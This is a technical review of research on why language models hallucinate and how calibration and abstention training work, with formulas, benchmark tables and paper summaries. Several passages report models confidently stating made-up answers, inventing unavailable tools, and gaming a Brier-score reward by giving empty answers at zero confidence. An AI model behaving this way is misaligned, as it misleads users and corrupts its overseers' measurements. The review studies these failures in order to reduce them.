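Errors in the training text cause some false output, so Kalai and colleagues rule out this cause by assuming the text has no errors. They then compare producing statements with a seemingly easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid. Any language model can be used for sorting because it gives every string a probability, and strings above some threshold can be classed as valid and the rest as invalid.

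Let $V$ be the valid strings among a finite set of plausible ones, and $E$ the errors. Half the items in the sorting test come from real text, and half are random draws from $E$. The model accepts a string if its probability exceeds $1/|E|$. Kalai and colleagues prove that

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta.$$

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the share of test items it sorts wrongly. The last term, $\delta$, is the gap between how often the model writes strings it accepts and how often those strings occur in real text.

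The proof handles wrongly accepted errors and wrongly rejected valid strings separately. The model gives each accepted error a probability above $1/|E|$, but that error makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, so accepted errors make up at least twice as large a share of the model's output as of the test. Suppose the valid strings the model rejects make up 30% of real text. The model must then write rejected strings 30% of the time, give or take $\delta$. Each of these has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so the valid ones can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of the output, and the rest of the rejected strings it writes are errors.

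Suppose the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". If text about birthdays always gives a date, a model that has learned this pattern but not the person's birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. With $\delta=0$, the bound is $1-2/364$, or 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

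A model can learn the patterns of spelling, so it separates correct spellings from incorrect ones well, and the bound allows a low error rate. Other errors arise because a model represents the problem badly. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when Kalai and colleagues asked it how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. Language models process tokens rather than letters, which makes letters awkward to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before answering, spelled the word out and found the one D.

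### Facts that occur once

Good–Turing estimation uses the birthdays in a training text to estimate how often questions will concern birthdays the text leaves out. The chance that the next question is about a missing birthday is roughly the share of birthday statements that are the only mention of someone's birthday. If that share is 20%, a pretrained model should get about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The birthdays mentioned once indicate how many others are missing, but they need not be the ones the model gets wrong, since it may have memorised them.

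In 2024, Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a version of this result without questions or abstentions. The newer version includes both. If $s$ is the share of $N$ training examples that give the only answer to their question, then with a probability of at least 99%

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;s-\frac{2}{\min|E|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta,$$

where $\min|E|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, 364 for birthdays. The correction for sample size matters. With a million examples and $s=20\%$, the guaranteed minimum is only about 8%, and it takes 100 million to raise it to 18%. No much stronger bound is possible, because Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm with $\delta=0$ whose error rate is at most slightly above $s$.

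The theorem assumes that right answers are random and unrelated to one another, that each fact has one wording, and that users ask about each subject as often as it comes up in the training text. Kalai and colleagues call this last assumption unrealistic and expect higher error rates where it fails. But people who ask mostly about celebrities would get fewer wrong dates. The theorem does not explain every invented fact. Models have often made up citations, even though books and articles are usually mentioned several times on web pages and in other works' references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the models store such facts poorly.

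### Why the bound does not bind a model that can abstain

A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates. The inequality still holds for it, but no longer guarantees any errors. In the birthday example, a model that always says "I don't know" has an error rate of zero. It gives all its probability to a reply that never occurs in the text, so $\delta$ is 1 and the bound falls to $1-2/364-1$, which is below zero.

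Kalai and colleagues call $\delta$ a measure of miscalibration, but it compares a model's output with its training text rather than the model's confidence with its accuracy. A model that declines to answer whenever it lacks a fact imitates that text poorly, yet its confidence in the answers it does give can be perfectly calibrated.

Pretraining keeps $\delta$ small. If a model wrote its high-probability strings too often or too rarely, scaling all their probabilities down or up by the same factor would lower its cross-entropy loss, so training tends to close the gap. The theorem already allows for "I don't know" replies. Adding them to the training text does not solve the problem, because the model would learn how often people write them about each subject, which has little to do with what the model has failed to learn. Later training therefore has to teach it when to decline.

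### What a test pays for guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with probability $c$ of being right has an expected score of $c$, and abstaining scores 0. Guessing therefore has the higher expected score whenever $c$ is above 0, even if the model picks a random date when asked for someone's birthday.

Now let a wrong answer cost $L$ points. The expected score of answering is $c-(1-c)L$, which is positive only if $c>L/(1+L)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence target $t$, the tester sets

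$$L=\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of a 60% guess | Expected score of an 80% guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Giving $t$ points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) shows how accuracy can favour the less reliable model. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, it would score −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

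Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks taken from popular leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They included GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice exams, SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from dozens of fields. The tenth, WildBench, has another language model grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. A reply that does not help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so an honest "I don't know" may score lower than a made-up answer.

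These scores affect models because developers use them to choose between training data, designs and finished versions. A method that replaces wrong guesses with abstentions usually loses a few lucky right answers too, so it scores lower. Reinforcement learning often uses right-or-wrong rewards, which directly train the model to guess rather than abstain.

### Raters and reward models mark down doubt

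In preference training, people compare pairs of replies. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict which reply they prefer. The language model then learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. A common shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added confidence scores to replies from a standard test of reward models. One copy of each reply got a random score from 7 to 10, and an otherwise identical copy got one from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently rated the more confident copy higher, whether the reply itself was good or bad. The researchers also found that language models' stated confidence varied before preference training but clustered near the top of the scale afterwards. In their own training runs,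 ordinary preference training generally raised accuracy but worsened both calibration and discrimination.

The bias against hedging comes partly from the human comparisons used to train reward models. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) counted hedges such as "I think" and emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" in data sets used to train a public reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the replies that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they preferred. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected replies, so the raters did not especially like displays of certainty either. The reward model's preferences were much stronger, with average scores of 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. These scores may exaggerate the effect on complete replies, because the model scored only openings such as "I think it's", with no answer after them.

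A plain wrong answer can mislead as much as an emphatic one. In an experiment in the same paper, people saw the opening of an AI system's answer to a hard question about a capital city and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on nearly 90% of the answers with plain openings, about the same share as those with emphatic openings, but only about 10% of those with hedged openings. Preference training can therefore make a model sound too sure just by removing its hedges.

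The bias persists in newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that every reward model tested preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. When the right answer contained a hedge, their accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

Some questions have no good answer, however much a model knows. For example, a dog's owner may ask how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram without mentioning the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 data sets containing more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. Some lack essential details or rest on false premises. Others ask about unknown facts, matters of opinion or events after the model's training. A reply counted as abstaining if it pointed out the problem or expressed uncertainty. A small language model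 judged the replies, and its judgements matched human ones 88% of the time.

The main comparison was between two models trained to reason at length and the ordinary chat models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average when they should have. They did worse even in mathematics, which their developers had specifically trained them to do. When the researchers deleted the background information from a problem, the reasoning models often invented the missing details and used them to solve it.

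When Kirichenko and colleagues raised one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved, but it abstained about as often on one set of mathematics problems and less often on another. The written reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. Part of the failure therefore occurs after the doubt arises, when the model turns its reasoning into a reply.

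Kirichenko and colleagues tested successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model released at every stage of training, to find out which stage was responsible. Abstention mostly rose as the model learned from example replies and then from preferences through DPO, although abstention on questions with missing context dropped sharply in the first of these stages. Abstention then fell in the last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

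The rise during DPO need not contradict the evidence that preference training causes overconfidence, because the experiments measured different behaviour. A model can learn to point out false premises, which raters may appreciate, and also learn to claim 90% confidence in every answer it gives. Likewise, Tao and colleagues found reasoning models better calibrated, but on multiple-choice questions that all had a right answer. Reasoning training seems to help a model assess its answers, but also to weaken its tendency to challenge flawed questions.

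The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025, so its figures do not describe current systems. A related effect appears in more recent work on agents. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) summarises experiments by Yin and colleagues in which models should have recognised that they had no suitable software tool for a task. Reinforcement learning for reasoning made them more likely to invent one, even when they were trained only on school mathematics, without tools.

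### Would rescoring the tests help?

Kalai and colleagues argue that dedicated hallucination tests will have little influence while the main leaderboards reward guessing. They want the established benchmarks to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question, as some human exams do. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) calls this an open rubric and tries it on SimpleQA with four models. The paper also tries a simple safeguard in which each model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they do not.

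| Model | Accuracy, no rubric | With safeguard | Score, stated penalty of 1 | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy but raised every model's penalised score. It also raised the penalised score when the question did not mention the penalty, so the penalty alone is enough to reward caution. Without the safeguard, stating the penalty raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models did not adjust enough. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard and would have done better by declining every question.

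Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence target, so a model could do well on open rubrics and still guess in ordinary conversation. Sorting replies into right, wrong and abstaining also leaves out useful hedges such as "I would guess". Someone must also choose the penalty for wrong answers. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but attach no numbers. An open rubric reduces this problem, because testers can use several penalties and check whether the model adapts to each.

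Some evaluations now penalize wrong answers. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50%. AA-Omniscience has a similar score, but it is a separate test of factual reliability, and Kalai and colleagues consider adding such tests insufficient.

Benchmark incentives are probably only part of the explanation. Leading developers compete on many of the same public tests, yet their models' hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience differ widely. OpenAI released a GPT-5 model that declined to answer half of the SimpleQA questions and scored slightly lower on accuracy than its predecessor. Developers can evidently release more cautious models under current scoring, though they would lose less by doing so if the scoring changed.

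A harder objection is that a model may not be able to apply the target it is given. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with prompts alone, on questions about obscure facts. When merely invited to say "I don't know" if unsure, GPT-5 mini answered only 29% of the questions and withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. Llama-3-8B answered almost none. A fuller prompt asked for a confidence rating, added some principles about honesty, and announced scores of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions, and 36% of its answers were wrong, compared with 53% when it had no such instructions. Under this scoring, answering is worthwhile only above 70% confidence, so an ideal model would have been right more than 70% of the time when it answered, compared with 64% for GPT-5 mini.

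Training models with a penalty for wrong answers has had mixed results. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for abstaining can greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had less success when they varied the confidence target in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. In a preliminary experiment with one small model (4 billion parameters), they gave the model a random confidence target $t$ with each mathematics problem and set the penalty for a wrong answer at $t/(1-t)$. The model learned to abstain more, but about equally often whatever the target, and it declined too many problems even when there was no penalty for a wrong answer. They then trained the model to state its confidence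 and used a separate rule to compare that confidence with the target.

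## How can training teach a model to report or act on its doubt?

Some developers aim to train a model to state a probability with each answer, so that the user can decide whether to rely on it. Others aim to train the model to decide for itself whether to answer. Wu and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence but could not train it to follow a confidence target, and later work explains why that was harder to teach.

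### A point for being right

Training a model on the Brier score alone can teach it to give wrong answers with zero confidence. The score rewards honest probabilities, but if an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the model reports $p$, its expected penalty is $p(1-p)$, which is zero for an answer that is sure to be wrong. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on this penalty alone, it soon gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of zero, which made it perfectly calibrated with an accuracy of zero.

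Their own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds one point for a right answer:

$$R=a-(q-a)^2$$

Here $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence. The expected reward is

$$p-\bigl[p(1-p)+(q-p)^2\bigr]=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

Whatever answer it gives, the model does best by reporting $q=p$, which earns $p^2$ on average. It therefore also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With confidence reported this way, an answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0, one with a 30% chance of being right earns an average of 0.09, and one with an 80% chance earns an average of 0.64.

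The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule too, but it does not work in the same way. With one point for a right answer, an honest report now earns

$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

An answer that is certain to be wrong still earns 0, but an answer given with an honest confidence of 30% earns −0.31 on average, and one at 50% earns −0.19. The model therefore scores better by giving a surely wrong answer whenever its best guess has less than about a 65% chance of being right. This happens because the reward penalizes right answers given with low confidence. At a confidence of 10%, a right answer earns $1+\ln 0.1=-1.30$, while a wrong one loses only 0.11. The penalty grows without limit as confidence approaches zero, so no fixed bonus for right answers can outweigh it in every case. A large bonus can make the problem rare, though. With ten points for a right answer, a surely wrong answer scores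 better only when the best guess has less than about one chance in 8,000 of being right.

Damani and colleagues used a guessing game to demonstrate the problem. The model saw up to five draws from a source with five possible outcomes and had to predict the next one, or give an invalid answer with zero confidence. When trained with the logarithmic score, it gave the invalid answer almost every time, whereas training with RLCR led it to make real predictions, with 34% accuracy and an ECE of 0.02. They did not see this collapse on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. Training with the logarithmic score gave 59.5% accuracy there, slightly below RLCR's 62.1%.

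The problem can occur outside toy tasks, however. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that with badly designed rewards, models can learn to answer selected questions wrongly on practical data sets too. They also worked out which rewards are safe. Let $f(q)$ be the reward for a right answer and $g(q)$ the reward for a wrong one. The conditions are

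$$f'(q)=(1-q)\,w(q),\qquad g'(q)=-q\,w(q),\qquad f(0)\ge g(0)$$

for some function $w$ that is never negative. The first two make honesty the best policy, because at $q=p$ the expected gain from claiming slightly more confidence exactly cancels the expected loss. The third requires that at zero confidence, a right answer pays at least as much as a wrong one.

RLCR only just satisfies the third condition, since right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. If a developer doubled the weight on the squared gap, an answer certain to be wrong would earn more on average than any honest guess with less than a 50% chance of being right. The conditions do allow an unlimited penalty for confident mistakes. For example, one of Tan and colleagues' safe rewards gives $q$ for a right answer and $q+\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. The choice of $w$ also determines whether slight overconfidence is penalized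 more or less than slight underconfidence, and in their experiments the trained models tended to err in the direction with the smaller penalty.

### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. They removed one of the two necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often have good reason to doubt its answer. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and its confidence. The table compares this model with the untrained model, a model trained on a right-or-wrong reward, and the right-or-wrong model combined with a separate network trained to judge its answers. The unfamiliar tasks are six tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and common sense.

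| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar ECE | Unfamiliar AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 54% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate judge | 63% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 54% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the ordinary reward, though accuracy was about one percentage point lower. On unfamiliar tasks, RLCR roughly halved the ECE to 0.21, so confidence still differed from accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. A user who relied on the HotpotQA figure would expect much better calibration on these tasks.

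Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and its replies were less than half as long. When they had the ordinary model write such an analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The size of the gain also depends on the model. With the newer Qwen3-8B, RLCR lowered the ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23. With Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics instead, the separate judge matched RLCR's ECE of 0.10 on mathematics and better distinguished correct answers from wrong ones (AUROC of 0.78 versus 0.67). But RLCR needed only one network and held up better on unfamiliar tasks.

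Averages over several tests can also make a model look better calibrated than it is. The model trained on the ordinary reward reported 85% to 100% confidence on nearly everything. It therefore looked well calibrated on a common-sense test where every method got about 90% right, even though its confidence hardly varied from question to question.

### Entropy, reasoning and several answers

Whether an answer is right or wrong is weak evidence of how likely it was to be right. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) therefore gave the model a more informative target. They sampled several answers to each question, measured how much their meanings varied, and used a separate set of graded answers to convert this variation into a probability of error. They then rewarded the model for stating an uncertainty close to that probability, with a penalty equal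 to the absolute difference between the two. This penalty would encourage the model to exaggerate its confidence or doubt if the target were a right-or-wrong outcome, but not when the target is already a probability.

On general-knowledge questions like those in training, the method's ECE was 0.07, compared with 0.16 for a model trained on the Brier score alone with its answers held fixed. On school mathematics, the figures were 0.03 and 0.33. The AUROC was almost the same for both models, at 0.67 on mathematics, so the method improved calibration but did not separate right answers from wrong ones any better. Like other methods based on agreement, it also misses errors that the model repeats, and its training target rewards confidence in them.

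*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) has the model state a second confidence within its reasoning. It penalizes any gap between the two confidences when the answer is right. When the answer is wrong, the penalty grows with the confidence stated in the reasoning. After training on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.16 on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 0.20 for RLCR, and Qwen3-8B had 0.17 compared with 0.22. Both models also kept slightly more of their accuracy than they did with RLCR.

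Part of this gain may simply come from lower confidence, because the extra penalties make the reward improper. If both penalties have a weight of 1 and the model is free to choose both figures, its best report for an answer with a 50% chance of being correct is 40%. That bias helps when models are overconfident, as they usually are on unfamiliar tasks. Qwen2.5-7B's AUROC on those tasks was 0.54 with either method, barely better than chance.

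In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give three answers to each question, with a confidence for each. Its reward was the total points for right answers minus the average squared gap between confidence and correctness. This suits medical diagnosis, where several conditions may be plausible. The model found more of the listed diagnoses than one trained to give single answers, and the confidence in its top answer had an ECE of 0.01. On hard HotpotQA questions, however, the ECE of the top answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for ordinary RLCR. Even after training, the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, leaving almost no probability for other answers, although the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time.

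Wu and colleagues asked for a confidence in each claim within an answer, although their training data graded only the final result. They first multiplied the claims' confidences to get a figure for the whole answer. Ten claims at 80% then give 11%, so a model can be suitably doubtful about a wrong answer while being overconfident in every claim. When they used the lowest confidence instead, the model had to single out a weak claim. This distinguished right from wrong claims better, with an AUROC of 0.79 instead of 0.74.

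### A fixed price for mistakes

A model that states calibrated confidence can already serve any confidence target, since a simple rule can withhold every answer below it. In fact, Wu and colleagues showed that a reward like RLCR's is an average over all possible targets. For a target $t$, let a right answer earn $1-t$, a wrong one lose $t$ and an abstention earn nothing. This is the usual penalty scheme, scaled down. If the model answers whenever its confidence $q$ exceeds $t$, then averaging over all targets from 0 to 1 gives

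$$\int_0^q(1-t)\,dt=q-\tfrac{1}{2}q^2\quad\text{for a right answer},\qquad -\int_0^q t\,dt=-\tfrac{1}{2}q^2\quad\text{for a wrong one.}$$

Doubling these amounts gives $1-(1-q)^2$ and $-q^2$, the rewards in RLCR. Tan and colleagues proved that every reward meeting their conditions is a weighted average of this kind over the targets, possibly plus a fixed bonus for being right.

Teaching the model to make the decision itself removes the need for a separate rule. The simplest way is to train it for a single target. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm that has the model answer the same question several times and makes replies with above-average rewards more likely. If the replies to a question include only abstentions and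 wrong answers, this reward favours the abstentions. A reward that gives −1 to everything except a right answer treats both alike, and in training it soon drove abstention to almost nothing.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, averaged over four sets of factual questions with no documents to consult. "Relabelled examples" is an older method in which the developer finds questions that the model never gets right in 256 attempts and trains it to reply "I don't know" to them. The last column can be calculated from the first two.

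| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt | 32% | 53% | 15% | 38% |
| Relabelled examples | 20% | 34% | 47% | 37% |
| Reward without credit for abstaining | 37% | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| TruthRL | 31% | 21% | 49% | 60% |

Only TruthRL made the model's answers more reliable. The model trained on relabelled examples abstained almost as often, but the answers it gave were no more accurate than before. This may be partly because this kind of training damaged its knowledge, since training it on correct answers alone also lowered its accuracy.

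A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile only above 50% confidence, so an ideal model would be right more than half the time on any set of questions it chose to answer. TruthRL's model met this standard on average but not on the hardest set, which required several steps of reasoning. It got 8% of those questions right and 16% wrong, so it would have scored higher by declining them all. The model did much better when it could consult documents. With them, TruthRL cut wrong answers on a broad set of factual questions from 43.5% to 19.4% of the total and raised right answers from 48.8% to 56.6%.

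The right penalty depends on the application. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, suggest a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, which correspond to confidence targets of 50% and 99%. But they trained a separate model for each penalty, and a model trained this way learns only whether its confidence is above or below one threshold. Damani and colleagues trained a model to abstain, then made it answer every question and state its confidence. Its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, not much better than the 0.37 of a model trained on right-or-wrong rewards.

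### How normalisation erased the penalty

A single model that could follow any target would be more useful, but Wu and colleagues' model abstained about equally often at every target. They blamed the noise from training on many targets at once. Mohamadi and colleagues argued that a single model lacks the capacity to serve every attitude to risk.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a more mundane cause in GRPO. After subtracting a group's average reward from each reply's reward, the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards vary. Take a group of four abstentions and four wrong answers:

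| Target | Reward for a wrong answer | Group average | Abstention and wrong answer, minus the average | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | −0.5 | +0.5 and −0.5 | +1 and −1 |
| 90% | −9 | −4.5 | +4.5 and −4.5 | +1 and −1 |

The penalty for a mistake is nine times as large at the higher target, but after the division the model receives the same signal in both cases. The same happens in any group with only two kinds of outcome. If every reply in a group has the same outcome, the model receives no signal, because each reply's score equals the average.

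The penalty still matters in groups with all three outcomes. Suppose a group has two right answers, one abstention and one wrong answer. At a target of 50% the average reward is 0.25, so the abstention scores below average and training discourages it. At 90% the average is −1.75, so training encourages it. But He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer as training went on. The model was therefore told the target in words, but the rewards gave it almost no incentive to use it.

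Their method, RLEC (reinforcement learning with explicit confidence targets), makes three changes:

1. It subtracts the group's average but does not divide by the standard deviation, so a larger penalty has a larger effect on the model.
2. It multiplies all rewards for a target $t$ by $(1-t)^b$. Without this, the penalty $t/(1-t)$ grows without limit as the target approaches 100%, and a few questions with high targets can dominate training. The expected reward for an answer with a chance $p$ of being right becomes $(1-t)^{b-1}(p-t)$. This is positive exactly when $p$ is above $t$, so the scaling does not change when the model should answer.
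3. It raises $b$ steadily from 0 to 1 during training. At 0 the differences between targets are large, which helps the model learn to tell them apart. At 1 no penalty exceeds one point, which keeps training stable.

Tests of the separate parts support this explanation. When He and colleagues put the division back, the model again abstained about equally often at every target. With $b$ fixed at 0, the model learned early to distinguish the targets, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. With $b$ fixed at 1, it did not learn to distinguish them.

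### Where RLEC misses its target

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 30,000 questions, half from mathematics and half from HotpotQA. They then tested it on eight sets of questions. As the reliability target in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. This shows that one small model can adapt to a target given in the prompt. But at the highest target, about 19% of its answers were still wrong, almost twice the 10% that a user who asked for 90% reliability would expect.

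The shortfall varies greatly between subjects. The next table gives the average number of percentage points by which accuracy fell below the target, over ten targets from 0% to 90%, with no credit for exceeding a target. A model that got every answer wrong would score 45.

| Test | Ordinary training | RLEC |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0 | 0 |
| HotpotQA | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 3.2 | 1.5 |
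| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 25.8 | 9.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 17.5 | 15.7 |
| AA-Omniscience | 29.2 | 25.9 |
| SimpleQA | 38.9 | 38.1 |

RLEC helped most in mathematics, which made up half of its training data, and hardly at all on obscure facts. The SimpleQA figure implies that only about 8% of the answers the trained model chose to give were right. On both factual tests, the model would have scored higher under He and colleagues' scoring if it had declined every question. They point out that errors on such tests often reflect missing knowledge. That explains the low accuracy, but a model that could recognise when it lacked the knowledge would have declined almost every question. Using a larger model did not solve the problem, since a 30-billion-parameter version still had a shortfall of 36.8 points on SimpleQA.

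In mathematics, control was much finer. He and colleagues varied the accuracy target on competition problems in steps of one percentage point, up to 95%, although training had stopped at 90%. As the target rose, abstention rose steadily, accuracy generally met or exceeded the target, and the number of wrong answers fell much faster than the number of right ones. An RLCR model offered coarser control because it stated its confidence only in multiples of 10%. With a separate rule to apply the target, however, the 4-billion-parameter RLCR model had a higher total score than RLEC, although it missed the targets by more. At 30 billion parameters, RLEC had the higher total score and missed the targets by less.

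### What calibration training teaches

The methods for reporting confidence and for deciding whether to answer both work well on questions like those in training and much less well elsewhere. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied what a model picks up when it learns to predict its own accuracy. Ten small open models answered multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic without writing out any reasoning.

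This format lets researchers calculate two quantities exactly. A model's accuracy on a question is the probability it gives to the right option. Its consistency is how concentrated its probabilities are, whether or not they favour the right option. For $M$ options with entropy $H$,

$$\text{consistency}=1-\frac{H}{\ln M}.$$

Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if that option is wrong. A prediction based only on consistency would be the same in both cases.

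Before training, the models' stated predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. Yax and colleagues then trained each model, together with a linear probe that read a prediction from its internal activity, on some topics and tested them on others. The correlation rose to 0.73. Training probably does not account for the whole increase, because the researchers also switched from asking the model for a number to reading its prediction with a probe. But the predictions had become useful, and the researchers could examine what they were based on.

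On medical topics outside the training set, one typical model's confidence correlated more closely with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). It predicted success on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. Its predictions never fell below 25%, the success rate of random guessing, although its accuracy was often close to zero. In arithmetic, confidence correlated more closely with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84), but the test questions, though new, lay between types of sum that the model had trained on. When models trained on arithmetic answered science or medical questions, their confidence again followed consistency.

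Yax and colleagues then measured how far each test question was in meaning from the nearest training questions. The farther away it was, the more closely the model's confidence followed the consistency of its answers instead of their accuracy. Confidence followed consistency from early in training, but it began to follow accuracy later and mainly on questions close to the training questions. They conclude that the models learned to judge how settled their own answers were, which works on any subject, and also learned which kinds of question they tended to get right, much as an outside observer might.

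This would explain several of the earlier results. Wu and colleagues trained a model only on mathematics and tested it on SimpleQA. Its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70, so some of what it learned about doubt carried over to facts. But it answered only 6% of the questions correctly, and its confidence was still about 46 percentage points too high. A model that bases its confidence on how settled its answers are could get better at ranking right answers above wrong ones without detecting that it is bad at the whole subject.

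Calibration training can lower a model's confidence in a wrong answer it always gives if the training data include similar questions on which it made similar mistakes. On questions unlike those, the model has no internal signal that distinguishes the wrong answer from a right one it knows well. It therefore still gives the wrong answer confidently, even after it has learned to report its doubts accurately elsewhere. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect some of these errors on its own, because it has access to its beliefs but not to the truth.

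The experiment does not show that larger or more capable models have the same limit. Most of the ten models tested had 3 to 9 billion parameters, and the researchers had compressed them to fit on a single processor. Multiple choice may also exaggerate the problem, because a model can keep choosing the same plausible wrong option but might give a different answer each time if it had to write its own. The models also had to predict their success immediately. Written reasoning might have helped, as RLCR's analysis step did slightly on unfamiliar tasks, where removing it raised the ECE from 0.21 to 0.26. Even on distant topics, consistency was a fairly good guide to accuracy, because models are more often consistently right than consistently wrong. It fails when they are consistently wrong, and developers have to find examples of those errors before they can use training to correct them.

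## Can a system recognise inputs unlike those it was trained on?

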